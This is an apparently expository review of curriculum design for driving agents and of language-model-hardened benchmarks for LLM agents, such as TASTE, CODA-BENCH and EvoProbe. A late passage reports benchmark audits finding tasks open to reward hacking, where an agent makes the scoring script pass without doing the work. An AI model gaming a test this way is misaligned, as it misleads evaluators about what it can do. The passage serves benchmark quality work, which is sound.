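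## Training driving agents on selected scenarios

Drivers usually can't see black ice, so they choose a speed according to how common they think it is. *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2022) uses this example to explain how a curriculum can make a self-driving car worse at ordinary driving. A teacher that looks for hard levels may pick icy roads far more often than they occur. A car trained on those roads may then overestimate how common ice is and drive too slowly in fair weather.

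Jiang and colleagues introduced the term curriculum-induced covariate shift for this mismatch between training and use, and worked out when it is harmful.

### When the mix of levels changes the best policy

Let h be the agent's history, meaning everything it has observed and done so far in a run. From that point on, a policy's expected return is

Σ b(θ | h) × R(θ, h),

where R(θ, h) is the return the policy will earn if the level is θ, and b(θ | h) is the probability of that level given the history. By Bayes' rule,

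b(θ | h) = b(θ) P(h | θ) / Σ b(θ′) P(h | θ′).

A curriculum replaces the base probabilities b(θ) with its own frequencies q(θ). P(h | θ) and R(θ, h) stay the same because both are conditional on the level. If the history is possible on only one level, that level has probability 1 under both b and q, so the shift does not affect the best action, as long as the curriculum includes every level that can occur in use. If several levels fit the history, their probabilities depend on the training frequencies, and the best action may too.

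So the shift can change the best policy only through parameters that stay uncertain to the agent, such as ice or another driver's intentions. The positions of walls in a maze don't cause this problem if the agent can see the whole maze.

Suppose that driving fast earns 10 points on a dry road and −100 on an icy one, while driving slowly earns 6 on either. If 1% of roads are icy, driving fast averages 8.9 points and is the better choice. If 20% of the training roads are icy, driving fast averages −12, so the agent learns to drive slowly. Driving slowly becomes the better choice once more than about 3.6% of roads are icy. An agent that could detect the ice would drive fast on dry roads and slowly on icy ones, whether 1% or 20% of roads were icy.

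This result applies to the best possible policy. A network with limited training can still do badly on levels it rarely encountered in training, even if it can tell the levels apart.

### A choice between an apple and a banana

Jiang and colleagues tested the idea in a dungeon game. The agent passes through up to eight rooms, kicks open the locked doors between them, and eats either an apple or a banana in the last room. Only one fruit is correct on each level, and the agent can't find out which. The apple is correct on 70% of levels. The reward for eating the correct fruit is 3 if it is the apple and 10 if it is the banana, and the wrong fruit gives no reward.

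Always eating the apple earns 0.7 × 3 = 2.1 on average, and always eating the banana earns 0.3 × 10 = 3.0, so the banana is the better choice even though it is usually wrong. The apple becomes the better choice when it is correct on more than 10/13 of levels, about 77%. A curriculum that raises that share from 70% to 80% therefore changes the best choice from the banana to the apple.

A teacher that maximises regret tends to switch between types of level as the agent's behaviour changes. An agent that always eats the banana has a regret of 3 on apple levels and none on banana levels, so the teacher picks apple levels. Once the agent switches to the apple, it has a regret of 10 on banana levels, so the teacher switches to those. Under robust PLR, the share of apple levels in training swung widely.

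Abdel Sadek and colleagues split average regret into the shortfall from the best policy for the given mix of levels and an irreducible part that no policy can remove. An agent that knew the correct fruit would average 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 10 = 5.1, so the irreducible part here is 5.1 − 3.0 = 2.1, which is all of the banana agent's regret.

Reaching an equilibrium would not solve the problem either. The agent would then minimize its worst-case regret by eating the apple 3/13 of the time, which gives a regret of about 2.3 on both kinds of level. It would average about 2.8 under the base distribution, less than the 3.0 it would get by always eating the banana. In the T-shaped mazes of Beukman and colleagues, a hidden goal used up training time that the agent needed for other mazes, while here the hidden fruit also leads the agent to a worse choice.

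After 200 million training steps, agents trained on random levels averaged a return of only about 1.0, apparently because they struggled to get through the rooms. Agents trained with robust PLR did worse. The best agents, trained with a curriculum that chose the rooms but left the apple's share at 70%, learned to eat the banana and got through more rooms. Robust PLR did less harm when Jiang and colleagues set the apple's true share further from 77%.

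### Two ways to correct the shift

Jiang and colleagues call the method that worked here *naive grounding*. The teacher chooses the visible parameters, such as the number of rooms, and the simulator draws the hidden ones from the base distribution. This works well when the hidden parameter affects only the final reward. But when the hidden parameter is whether the road is icy, the agent rarely practises on ice, because ice is rare in the base distribution.

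Importance weights have a similar drawback. They would restore the correct averages but also reduce the influence of the icy runs to match how often icy roads occur in real driving.

The other correction, Sample-Matched PLR or SAMPLR, lets the teacher keep choosing icy roads and changes what the agent learns from them:

1. Pick a track with high estimated regret, as robust PLR does.
2. At each step of the run, copy the car's exact position and motion into a second simulator.
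3. In the copy, redraw the ice on the part of the track that the car has not yet reached. Use the probabilities that follow from the base distribution and the ice met so far.
4. Apply the agent's action in the copy, and train the agent on the reward and next state that result.

In the racing experiment, a track's ice rate follows a Beta(1, 15) distribution, with an average of 1/16, or about 6%. After n icy tiles and m clear ones, the expected rate on the rest of the track is

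(1 + n) / (16 + n + m).

Suppose the teacher picks a track with 40% ice, and 8 of the first 20 tiles are icy. In the copy, an average of 9/36 (25%) of the remaining tiles will be icy. The agent therefore gets plenty of practice in the situations that ice creates, but it learns to expect only as much ice ahead as the evidence supports.

Jiang and colleagues prove that if training reaches an equilibrium, the agent's decisions on every level, including rare ones, are close to the best a driver with correct beliefs could make. Training on random levels guarantees only that the agent performs close to the best on average, so it may still act badly in rare situations.

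SAMPLR requires a simulator that can restart from any state, and a known base distribution for the hidden parameters. Weather records could supply that distribution for ice, but any error in them would carry over to the policy. The method also needs a way to calculate the correct beliefs, which was easy here because the second simulator could count the icy tiles. The racing network has no memory of earlier frames, so the calculated beliefs use information that the agent can't remember. Training took 42 hours, compared with 24 for the other methods.

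### Results on icy racetracks

Jiang and colleagues trained cars on random tracks and tested them on replicas of Formula One tracks. A car cannot accelerate or brake on an icy tile, and the ice is invisible. Completing a track earns 1,000 points, minus 0.1 for every time step. The table shows mean returns over ten training runs.

| Ice on the test tracks | Random levels | Robust PLR, uncorrected | Naive grounding | SAMPLR |
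|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic, about 6% on average | 581 | 543 | 618 | 616 |
| 20% | 332 | 323 | 363 | 393 |
| 40% | 95 | 43 | 75 | 195 |
| 60% | −76 | −115 | −79 | −1 |

At realistic ice rates, SAMPLR and naive grounding performed about equally well, and both clearly beat uncorrected replay. Their lead over random levels is less certain, because the results for random levels varied a lot between training runs. At 40% ice, SAMPLR did far better than every other method, but its agents still drove badly. Their return of 195 can mean that the car covered little more than a fifth of the track.

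Uncorrected replay showed the cars less ice than random training did, and it did not make them too cautious, contrary to the black-ice story. The regret estimates were probably higher on clear tracks because cars earn higher returns there and so can also fall further short. A search for high regret therefore won't necessarily produce too many dangerous levels, and a designer should check how often each hidden condition occurs in training.

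### Automatic curricula at intersections

In the racing tasks, each car drove alone. Abouelazm, Weinstein and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Curriculum Learning for Driving Scenarios*, applied ACCEL to intersections without traffic lights in the CARLA simulator, where the agent drives from camera images. They marked evenly spaced points along each road. The free parameters are what is placed at each point (a vehicle, an obstacle or nothing) and each vehicle's destination, desired speed and distance from the centre of the lane.

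The score is positive value loss, as in the original ACCEL. An edit can change the agent's destination or add, remove or alter another vehicle. Abouelazm and colleagues compared this curriculum with training for the same number of steps on either a fixed set of scenarios or random ones. They tested the agents on random scenarios at intersections not used in training, with 50%, 75% or 100% of the maximum number of vehicles and obstacles.

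| Traffic density | Fixed set: success / collision | Random: success / collision | Curriculum: success / collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45% / 53% | 71% / 29% | 80% / 20% |
| 75% | 31% / 67% | 55% / 45% | 68% / 32% |
| 100% | 16% / 83% | 35% / 65% | 56% / 44% |

The curriculum did best at every density, and its lead over random training grew from 9 points in the lightest traffic to 21 in the heaviest. Its training scenarios became more crowded than the random ones, so the agent had more practice in heavy traffic.

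Some of this lead may just be faster learning. At 75% density, the curriculum was 33 points ahead after 1 million training updates and 13 points ahead after 2 million, when the agent trained on random scenarios was still improving. The lightest traffic also represents ordinary driving poorly. Abouelazm and colleagues generated it at random instead of matching it to real roads, and even the best agent collided in a fifth of its runs.

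*Diverse and Adaptive Behavior Curriculum for Autonomous Driving*, by Abouelazm, Ratz and colleagues (2025), describes a teacher that drives the cars around the student, the driving agent being trained. A setting λ determines how these cars behave toward the student. At λ = 1 they help it reach its destination, at λ = 0 they mostly pursue their own goals, and at λ = −1 they try to obstruct it. Training gets harder when the student succeeds in more than 75% of runs and easier when it succeeds in fewer than 25%. The comparison agent trained only among CARLA's standard cars, which follow fixed traffic rules.

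| Traffic in the test | Curriculum agent: success / collision | Rule-trained agent: success / collision |
|---|---|---|
| CARLA's standard cars | 72% / 21% | 76% / 3% |
| Helpful (λ = 1) | 65% / 31% | 43% / 38% |
| Self-interested (λ = 0) | 45% / 53% | 47% / 53% |
| Obstructive (λ = −1) | 40% / 58% | 41% / 59% |

Among the standard cars, the curriculum agent collided seven times as often as the rule-trained agent, although Abouelazm and colleagues describe the curriculum agent as safer there. The two agents were practically equal in the hardest traffic. The curriculum agent drove faster, at 2.2 m/s compared with 1.35 m/s. The rule-trained agent often waited for every other car to clear the intersection and ran out of time in 18% of its runs. Such waiting is a fault, but a much less serious one than colliding in a fifth of all runs.

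Curriculum-induced covariate shift may be part of the explanation. The student does not observe λ, so it must predict whether another car will give way, and it trained partly among cars that gave way to help it. However, the rule-trained agent had the advantage of being tested in the same kind of traffic it trained in, and the experiment can't separate these two causes.

### Replaying recorded traffic at scale

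Recorded traffic is much closer to a base distribution than randomly placed cars are. *Scaling Curriculum Learning For Autonomous Driving* (Koprulu, Paz and colleagues, 2026) uses scenes recorded by the robotaxi company Waymo in GPUDrive, a simulator that runs hundreds of scenes in parallel. A single policy drives all the controlled cars in a scene. The paper's system, CL4AD, can't change a scene and only selects which recording to use next.

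CL4AD uses PLR's replay formula with one of seven scores. Three are estimates of regret: the average size of the prediction errors, positive value loss and MaxMC. The fourth is learnability, and the fifth is a stricter version of learnability that counts a car as successful only if it also avoids collisions and stays on the road. The last two measure how much the cars' paths or actions differ from those of the recorded drivers. Koprulu and colleagues compared these scores with uniform sampling and four simple rules that favoured scenes with many cars, few cars, fast cars or cars far apart.

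CL4AD calculates learnability, p(1 − p), using the share p of cars in a scene that reach their goals, whereas sampling for learnability runs the agent on each level many times. One failure gives a score of 0.25 in a scene with two cars, but only about 0.05 in a scene with twenty. The score therefore came to favour scenes with few cars as the policy improved, while the regret scores came to favour crowded ones.

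With 1,000 training scenes, the replay methods reached 99% success on test scenes about a billion simulator steps before uniform sampling did, cutting training time by 77%. With 10,000 scenes, the best scores reduced the number of steps by more than 55%, and with 80,000, learnability reduced it by 72%. At the largest scale, simply favouring crowded scenes worked equally well.

The replay agents' collision and off-road rates fell to nearly zero on the test scenes, but the test was easy. The public test recordings leave out what happened next, so each car's goal was only about one second's drive away, which left very little time for a collision.

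Koprulu and colleagues also measured how closely the final agents trained on 1,000 scenes matched recorded driving, on a scale where 1 is best. Uniform sampling scored 0.69 overall, and the replay methods scored between 0.63 and 0.66. On the component for staying on the road, uniform sampling scored 0.90 and the replay methods scored between 0.69 and 0.80. When the other cars followed their recorded paths, the component scores fell to 0.80 for uniform sampling and between 0.42 and 0.65 for replay. Human drivers seldom leave the road, so the lower scores suggest that the replay agents left it more often than the agents trained with uniform sampling.

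Selecting scenes made training on recorded traffic much faster, but the resulting agents drove less like people than agents trained with uniform sampling. Koprulu and colleagues say this is because uniform sampling stays closer to the recorded data. They also point out that the reward depends only on reaching the goal, avoiding collisions and staying on the road, so no choice of scenes can make the agents drive realistically.

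The selection was also mild. The replay formula used β = 2 or 4, compared with 0.3 in the fruit experiment. With 1,000 scenes, a score-based draw is only 6 to 32 times as likely to pick the top-ranked scene as the bottom-ranked one. At β = 0.3, the ratio would be about 10 billion. Stronger selection might distort the agents' expectations more, and a test on separately chosen hard scenes would be needed to show whether it also made the agents more robust.

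### Ordinary traffic and hard scenarios

On ordinary recorded traffic, selecting difficult scenarios usually brings only a small improvement. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lamarck's Driving School*, trained agents in four ways from the same 400 Waymo scenes and tested them on 100 other Waymo scenes and 83 from nuScenes, another collection of recorded traffic. CAT, the adversarial method in their comparison, changes another car's path in a recorded scene so that the car threatens the agent. The table shows averages over five agents.

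| Training scenarios | Waymo: success / collision | nuScenes: success / collision |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded scenes, no selection | 79.6% / 18.2% | 65.5% / 22.2% |
| From easy to hard | 81.0% / 15.2% | 66.5% / 22.9% |
| Adversarial (CAT) | 81.6% / 16.2% | 66.5% / 20.0% |
| Six stages found by search | 85.4% / 13.2% | 69.2% / 21.9% |

Adversarial training did not visibly harm ordinary driving and may have improved it slightly. For the method in the last row, Ye and colleagues trained agents briefly on many different mixes of scenarios, kept the mixes that produced the best drivers, and averaged them into a fixed sequence. They did not score scenarios by difficulty or risk. The sequence moves from dense traffic to smooth, well-spaced traffic, then to fast and crowded roads, and finally to calm driving, so it does not get steadily harder.

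This supports their argument that difficulty is a poor guide to what an agent should train on next. However, the comparison favours their method because the search evaluated each mix on ordinary scenes from the same two collections as the final test. The search also used ten times as many training steps as one run of the finished sequence.

*RAD-2* (2026) compares driving models trained on scenes selected for safety, on scenes selected for efficient progress, and on both. Training only on the safety scenes reduced risk but made the car less efficient, while training only on the efficiency scenes made it less safe. Training on both gave the best balance of safety and efficiency.

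Impossible scenarios can also make a car too cautious. If the car crashes whatever it does, it receives the same penalty for every action and can't learn which one was better. In *From Attacks to Curricula*, Mei, Nie and colleagues (2026) therefore train their scenario generator to favor dangerous situations that an expert driver can survive. The expert is a rule-based program with access to every other car's future path. To survive, it must avoid a collision and complete enough of the route.

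A second network predicts how likely the current agent is to succeed in each scenario, and training favours scenarios where the predicted chance of success is low. Mei and colleagues report that this took up to 40.6% fewer training steps than a baseline method, and that the agent had fewer collisions and completed more of the route in both normal and adversarial traffic. This is the clearest claim among the driving studies of an improvement in both kinds of traffic.

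Hidden parameters remain a problem even with their expert check. An expert that knows a car is about to swerve can brake before there is any sign of it. The scenario then counts as solvable, but a driver without that knowledge could survive it only by always driving cautiously. If such scenarios are common in training but rare on real roads, the agent may still learn to be too cautious.

*Collision Snapshot Guided Time-Reversed Safety-Critical Scenario Generation* (2026) tests agents on 200 randomly chosen Waymo scenes and, separately, on scenes from the riskiest 20%. Agents trained on the collisions it generates completed more of the route on the random scenes than agents trained with three other generators, and kept a low collision rate.

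The best agents of Ye and colleagues still crashed in 13% of ordinary Waymo scenes. A weak driver can improve on both ordinary and hard scenes because it still lacks skills that both require. For a car that rarely crashes, a small change in how cautiously it drives could matter more. If a curriculum raised such a car's crash rate from one in 100,000 scenes to one in 10,000, a test on 200 ordinary scenes would still have a 98% chance of recording no crashes.

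## Automatically hardened tasks for language-model agents

Driving agents still fail on ordinary scenes often enough for tests to distinguish between them, but many older tests have become too easy for language-model agents. In τ²-Bench, for example, agents handle customer requests for an airline, a shop and a phone company, and Gemini-3-Flash has solved up to 94% of the phone company tasks. Benchmark builders have therefore started using language models to write harder tasks.

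For language-model agents, a level is a whole task, made up of the user's request, the files or database records available to the agent, and the rule for scoring the result. Most of the free parameters are text. A search over them can easily produce an impossible task, which can't be identified from the score alone because agents also score zero on very hard tasks.

### TASTE: longer requests and less helpful customers

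*A Matter of TASTE* (Keren, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) extends τ²-Bench. In this benchmark's tasks, the agent calls tools, such as a flight search or a cancellation, while chatting with a second language model that plays the customer. The agent succeeds if the company's database ends up in the correct state.

Most benchmark authors write a request and then work out which tool calls it needs. TASTE does this in reverse:

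1. Sample sequences of tools. A simple statistical model picks each tool based on the previous two. It learns from sequences that a language model has labelled plausible or implausible. Training raised the share of plausible sequences from 6.7%, for tools picked at random, to 86.7%.
2. Group 2,000 sampled sequences by similarity and keep the most central one in each group. This gave 50 sequences for the airline and 114 each for the shop and the phone company.
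3. Have a language model write a customer's story and the database records that make the sequence necessary. This is the base task, and its instructions are deliberately clear.
4. Have a language model harden the task. It adds misleading records and rewrites the customer's instructions, but keeps the correct tool calls.

In one base task, an airline customer gives both reservation numbers when asked, pays with a card on file and requests the $50 in compensation they are due. In the hardened version, the customer makes the agent look up the reservations, insists on a card that isn't on file, falsely claims a higher membership level and demands $150. The customer has to give in eventually if the agent holds firm, so the agent can still reach the correct outcome.

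Before TASTE accepts a base task, a program checks that the records exist and that the correct tool calls run, and a language model looks for conflicts with company policy. A *verifier agent* must then complete the task. As hints, it sees the correct calls out of order and with some details missing, which it has to get from the customer. Hardened tasks go through the policy review and the verifier again. If a hardened task keeps failing, TASTE tries a milder version and finally falls back to the base task.

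Keren and colleagues tested six models, the newest from February 2026. These are the success rates on the original and new tasks, with Gemini-3-Flash as the customer:

| Agent | Airline | Shop | Phone company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% → 64% | 67% → 54% | 81% → 72% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 72% → 34% | 88% → 44% | 90% → 55% |
| GPT-5.2 | 57% → 49% | 92% → 59% | 55% → 44% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 58% → 21% | 79% → 36% | 35% → 27% |
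| DeepSeek-3.1 | 49% → 41% | 47% → 47% | 53% → 48% |
| Qwen-32B | 50% → 13% | 48% → 27% | 40% → 38% |

The paper's abstract makes the fall look larger by reporting that Gemini-3-Flash dropped from 82–94% to 28–61%. The 28% is the share of airline tasks that the model solved in all three attempts, and the matching figure for the original tasks is 68%. Both ranges combine results from two simulated customers, Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5.2, but leave out the airline tasks with the Gemini customer, where the model fell from 72% to 34%. Leaving out those same results, the range for single attempts on the new tasks is 44–61%.

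The new tasks are also longer as well as hardened, so these drops reflect both changes. The new airline tasks need 11.4 tool calls on average, compared with 2.8 for the originals. To isolate the effect of hardening, Keren and colleagues ran two agents on base and hardened versions of the airline and shop tasks. Success rates were 36–55% lower on the hardened versions when a Gemini 3 model did the hardening, and 16–37% lower when GPT-5.2 did it. They chose Gemini for the benchmark because its hardening caused the larger drop.

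They also adapted TASTE to AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents write code to operate apps and there is no simulated customer.

| Agent | 24 original tasks | 50 base tasks | The same 50, hardened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 87.5% | 86% | 56% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 75.0% | 84% | 50% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 79.2% | 84% | 60% |
| DeepSeek-3.1 | 41.7% | 84% | 54% |

All four agents scored much lower on the hardened tasks than on TASTE's base tasks. But DeepSeek-3.1 still scored higher on the hardened tasks than on the original benchmark, because the base tasks were so easy for it. A large drop after hardening therefore doesn't guarantee that a new benchmark is harder than the one it extends.

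### CODA-BENCH: rewording a question until a model fails

In *CODA-BENCH*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) search over the wording of questions about data. The agent works in a file system with an average of 980 files, and must find the right ones and write code to calculate the answer. The files come from Kaggle, a website where analysts share datasets and worked analyses. Each correct answer is a result that an analyst published there, which Zhang and colleagues reproduced by rerunning the analyst's code.

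GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and Kimi K2 take part in the rewording. In each round, three of them, chosen at random, try to answer the question, and the fourth is the generator.

| Models that answer correctly | Next step |
|---|---|
| All three | The generator removes hints, and the new wording goes into another round |
| One or two | A human reviewer accepts or rejects the task |
| None | The generator reads the failed attempts and decides whether the task is defective or just difficult |

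The generator looks for missing information, more than one defensible answer, and more than one dataset that fits the question. It repairs defective tasks and sends them into another round. A task that hasn't settled after five rounds is dropped. The paper is inconsistent about tasks that are difficult but not defective. In the main text they go to a human reviewer, but in the pseudocode they are rejected. If the pseudocode is right, the benchmark has no tasks that all three sampled models failed in the final round.

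Of 1,395 candidate questions, 242 dropped out during these rounds and human reviewers rejected another 144, leaving 1,009.

Zhang and colleagues give before-and-after results for only one question. The first version included instructions to split the entries in the "listed_in" column and count the categories of TV shows. The final version asked only for the five most common genres of TV shows and their counts. All three models solved the first two versions, and two solved the last.

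That is weak evidence that the question got harder. Suppose each model has a 90% chance of answering correctly and the rewording has no effect. At least one of three models will then fail in 27% of rounds, and there is a 79% chance of this happening within five rounds. Since the process stops at the first partial failure, most such questions would seem harder by luck alone. Gilewicz and colleagues avoided this selection noise in the robot benchmark by ranking and scoring levels on separate runs. Running the final wording several more times would remove it here too.

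The best agent answered 61.1% of the finished benchmark correctly. There is no score for the original wordings, so the effect of the rewording on the whole benchmark is unknown. Much of the difficulty probably comes from choosing the right files rather than from the rewording. On a subset of 119 harder tasks, an agent based on GPT-5.5 improved from 44.5% to 68.9% when Zhang and colleagues told it which files to use.

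### EvoProbe: new tasks based on earlier failures

In *EvoProbe* (Guo, Xie and colleagues, 2026), models write entire tasks, including the description, the software environment and the scoring script. The tasks are cybersecurity exercises that run in isolated containers. Each exercise has four to six scored steps worth ten points in total.

In the first round, eight models acted as *examiners*. They studied 17 exercises from Cybench, an existing benchmark, and wrote new ones in six categories. The same eight models then tried to solve the exercises and judged the attempts. Guo and colleagues used the scores and the judges' notes to compile feedback on the stage at which agents got stuck and why. Common reasons were relying on an untested assumption and giving up on exploration too early. In the second round, three of the examiners used this feedback to write new exercises that targeted the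 weaknesses.

Every task had to start up correctly and give full marks to a reference solution. Guo and colleagues discarded tasks on which one designated model got full marks. When a trial run failed, review agents read the run's record and the task's code to decide whether the tested agent or the environment caused the failure. They checked, for instance, whether the tested agent could have obtained the information it needed. Human reviewers made the final decision. Of the 169 candidate tasks, 66 passed.

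| Tasks | Mean score out of 10 | Solved at least once in three runs | Solved in all three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 48 from the first round | 5.87 | 52% | 30% |
| The 18 of these by the three chosen examiners | 4.07 | 24% | 10% |
| 18 from the second round | 3.59 | 19% | 6% |

Guo and colleagues picked the three examiners whose first-round tasks had the lowest scores, and this choice accounts for most of the total fall (1.8 points). The second round lowered the mean by another 0.48 points. The paper also reports that the number of model and task combinations solved in all three runs fell by 40%, from 15 to 9 out of 144.

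All eight models scored lower in the second round, but they all faced the same 18 tasks, so a few unusually hard ones would have lowered every score. On the other hand, the three examiners' first-round tasks had been selected for low scores. Some of those low scores were probably luck, so without feedback, second-round scores should have been slightly higher. The experiment had no comparison group of second-round tasks written without feedback, so it could not isolate the effect of feedback.

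### Hard tasks and unfair ones

Bercovich (2026) argues for adversarial benchmarks in *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task*, drawing on experience as a reviewer for Terminal Bench, which tests agents on programming and system administration. People write prompts to help an agent succeed, but a benchmark is meant to test whether it can. A good task should therefore state its goal clearly and only once, without hints. It should also resist cheating, even if the models tested so far haven't cheated.

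For Bercovich, though, the difficulty of an adversarial task should come from the problem itself, such as working out an approach or finding the cause of a fault. The aim isn't to make the score as low as possible, and making a task bigger doesn't make it better. If an agent fails because it put a dollar sign in a number field, that clerical error is weak evidence of whether it can solve the problem.

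By this standard, removing hints, as CODA-BENCH does, is a good way to harden a task if the question stays clear. TASTE does less well, because part of its difficulty comes from asking for more things in one conversation. Its false claims and decoy records are easier to defend, since they test whether an agent checks what a customer says. All three systems also rely on instructions written by language models. Bercovich calls such instructions the most common problem in submitted tasks and says people should write them by hand or edit them heavily.

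When an agent fails, Bercovich recommends reading the record of the run to decide whether the task was hard or unfair. The instructions may have left out something the author knew, or the scoring script may have rejected a correct solution. If five runs of the same task fail in the same way, the cause may be a fault in the task or a trivial obstacle. In one case, GPT-5 got stuck because it kept opening a text editor that it couldn't operate.

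This check becomes more important when a search selects tasks for low scores, because the search also selects broken tasks. Suppose 50 of 1,000 candidate tasks are broken, so that every agent fails them, and a good agent fails 95 of the other 950. Keeping only the tasks it fails leaves 145, of which 34% are broken, compared with 5% of the original candidates.

A solvability check reduces this share but doesn't eliminate it. Keren and colleagues tested their verifier on original τ²-Bench tasks that other researchers had already reviewed and corrected. Of the shop tasks it passed, 97% were valid, partly because only 9 of the 86 tasks were broken. It passed 83% of the valid tasks and, as the published rates imply, two of the nine broken ones. If these rates held for the 145 failed tasks in the example, the verifier would pass about 79 valid tasks and 11 broken ones, so about one in eight of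 the remaining tasks would still be broken. In the airline tests, it passed none of the eight broken tasks.

Keren and colleagues also examined the 15 new tasks that no agent had solved and found all of them valid. This is good evidence that the benchmark's hardest tasks are sound. The check doesn't cover tasks that an agent occasionally solves by chance, for example by guessing at an ambiguous instruction.

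Zhang and colleagues read 200 failed attempts and sorted them into four types: finding the wrong data, misunderstanding the task, writing the wrong code, and crashes or timeouts. They had no category for faulty tasks, so any failure caused by one would have counted as the agent's mistake.

One of their published failures is a borderline case. The agent had to find the whole-number factor by which the combined level of three air pollutants changed between 2017 and 2018. It treated missing measurements as zero and answered 2, while the reference solution excluded every day with a missing measurement and got 3. The agent's method is hard to defend, because a missing measurement doesn't mean the pollutant was absent. But the question doesn't specify a method, and an analyst could also reasonably average each pollutant separately and add the averages, which might give a third answer.

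Defects can also make scores too high. Bercovich reports an audit of five public benchmarks for terminal agents in which over 15% of tasks were open to *reward hacking*, where an agent gets the scoring script to pass it without doing the work. A search for low scores will discard such a task if the models in the search exploit the flaw. If they don't, the task stays in the benchmark, and a later model may exploit it to get credit for a problem it didn't solve. Bercovich suggests finding these flaws before publication by running each task once with an instruction to cheat.

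### How filtering changes rankings

The main objection to adversarial benchmarks is that they may be unfair to some models. Suppose models A and B each answer 800 of 1,000 questions correctly, and their errors are unrelated. If a benchmark builder keeps only the 200 questions that A got wrong, A scores 0% and B scores about 80%, although they are equally good. A third model that is just as accurate but shares half of A's errors would score 50%.

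Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, measured this effect with 18 language models. They used each model in turn to filter four existing tests of language understanding. The method trains many simple classifiers on the model's internal representation of each question, removes the questions that most of the classifiers answer correctly, and repeats the process on the rest.

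Filtering the questions with stronger models made the tests harder for nearly all the models. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full set of questions. After filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45%, compared with about 33% for guessing.

Changing the filter also changed the models' ranking. Models built on the same base as the filter did much worse than others, as A's relative does in the example. Part of the change in ranking may be noise, because when every model scores between 35% and 45%, a few lucky answers can move one several places. On the two tests where scores stayed well above chance, stronger models still tended to rank higher, though not in a consistent order.

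The filtered tests also contained too many questions whose answers the human annotators had disagreed on, so comparisons between models depended heavily on the most disputed questions. Some of the disputed questions may have no single correct answer.

Phang and colleagues studied models that classify short texts, and their method filters existing questions instead of writing new ones. The TASTE results suggest that rankings can still shift when language models harden the tasks. With Gemini-3-Flash as the customer, DeepSeek-3.1 rose from last place to third on both the airline and shop tasks, mainly because its scores dropped so little. Gemini-3-Flash fell from joint first to fourth on the airline tasks. It also lost more points than any other agent in all three domains, though only by a small margin in the airline and shop domains.

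Gemini 3 models wrote, hardened and checked these tasks, so Gemini-3-Flash may have done badly because the tests came from its own family. But it also had some of the highest original scores, which left more room to drop, and its results depended on which model simulated the customer. With GPT-5.2 in that role, Gemini-3-Flash scored 56% on the new airline tasks instead of 34%, and it kept first place among the five agents tested that way. Separating these causes would require hardening the same tasks with models from several families and comparing the full rankings.

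In the AppWorld experiment, the hardening targeted Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini-3-Flash. Their scores fell by 30 and 34 points, while those of the two DeepSeek models fell by 30 and 24. Phang and colleagues would predict the larger average drop for the targeted models, but each score comes from one run of 50 tasks and has a standard error of about 7 points.

A model may have an advantage on tasks it wrote itself. Guo and colleagues' published averages imply that GPT-5.6-Luna scored about 6.4 on its own six first-round tasks and 4.4 on the twelve written by the other two chosen examiners. For the other solvers, Luna's tasks were only slightly easier than those twelve. GPT-5.6-Terra showed no such advantage on its own tasks, and six tasks per examiner are too few to settle the question.

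CODA-BENCH's changing pool is a sensible protection because no single model determines which questions survive, but it can't protect against weaknesses that all four models share. A model from outside those four families might lack these weaknesses and gain an advantage. DeepSeek's was the only such model in the final test. Scores on the original wordings would show whether its score fell less than the others', but Zhang and colleagues don't report any.

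### Regret, learnability and falsification in text

TASTE's solvability check resembles PAIRED's method of estimating regret. The reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and the best possible return on a verified task is 1, so an agent's regret on that task is its failure rate. The verifier serves the same purpose as PAIRED's antagonist, a second student whose success shows that a maze can be solved.

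The comparison with PAIRED fails because the verifier is given most of the correct tool calls as hints, while PAIRED's two students see the same maze. In the T-shaped mazes of Beukman and colleagues, an agent with a hint would always turn the correct way, but one without it can only guess. Similarly, the verifier's success doesn't prove that an agent without hints could work out what the customer wants. TASTE also doesn't measure regret while it hardens the customer-service tasks. A language model predicts what will mislead an agent, and the tested agents don't attempt the tasks until the benchmark is finished.

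CODA-BENCH uses a selection rule closer to learnability, p(1 − p). It sends a question to human review when one or two of three models answer it, so p is 1/3 or 2/3 and learnability is 0.22, close to its maximum of 0.25. However, p here is the share of different models that succeed once, while in training it is the share of attempts on which a single agent succeeds. A question that GPT-5.2 always solves and Kimi K2 never solves counts as partly solved across the pool, but has zero learnability for both models. No agent is learning from these questions, so the main reason to prefer partly solved ones is that they separate strong models from weak ones.

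EvoProbe works most like a falsifier, because it uses the results of failed runs to decide what to try next. Its partial marks resemble the robustness score that measures how close a car came to a collision. But when a driving falsifier reduces a gap from 10 metres to 9, the next run will probably be slightly more dangerous. An EvoProbe examiner writes each new exercise from scratch, so the exercise may not be close in difficulty to the one that inspired it.

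All three systems have this problem to some extent, because small changes in text can have large effects. ACCEL edits mazes on the assumption that the neighbours of a hard level are usually hard too. Removing one phrase from a data question, however, may leave its difficulty unchanged or give it two correct answers. TASTE chooses varied tasks using a distance between tool sequences, in which swapping one search tool for another adds 0.33 and swapping a search for a cancellation adds 1. It has no such distance for the customer's wording.

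### No base distribution of user requests

None of the three systems has a base distribution, so their scores don't estimate typical-case performance. TASTE takes one sequence from each group, regardless of how common that kind of request is among real customers. Its plausibility judge is told to accept unusual requests, and some of the resulting tasks are odd, such as a shop task in which the customer asks for the same list of product categories three times.

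Importance weights can't correct for this, because nobody knows how often real customers make each request, and the chance that the system generates it depends on a long chain of model calls, checks and retries.

A company with its own logs could use a rougher correction, weighting the agent's success rate on each type of request by how common that type is, as testers can do with types of driving scenario. It would have to estimate how common the customer's behavior is as well as the subject of the request. A hardened cancellation request comes from a customer who lies about the order, so weighting it by the frequency of all cancellation requests would make the agent look much worse than it is.

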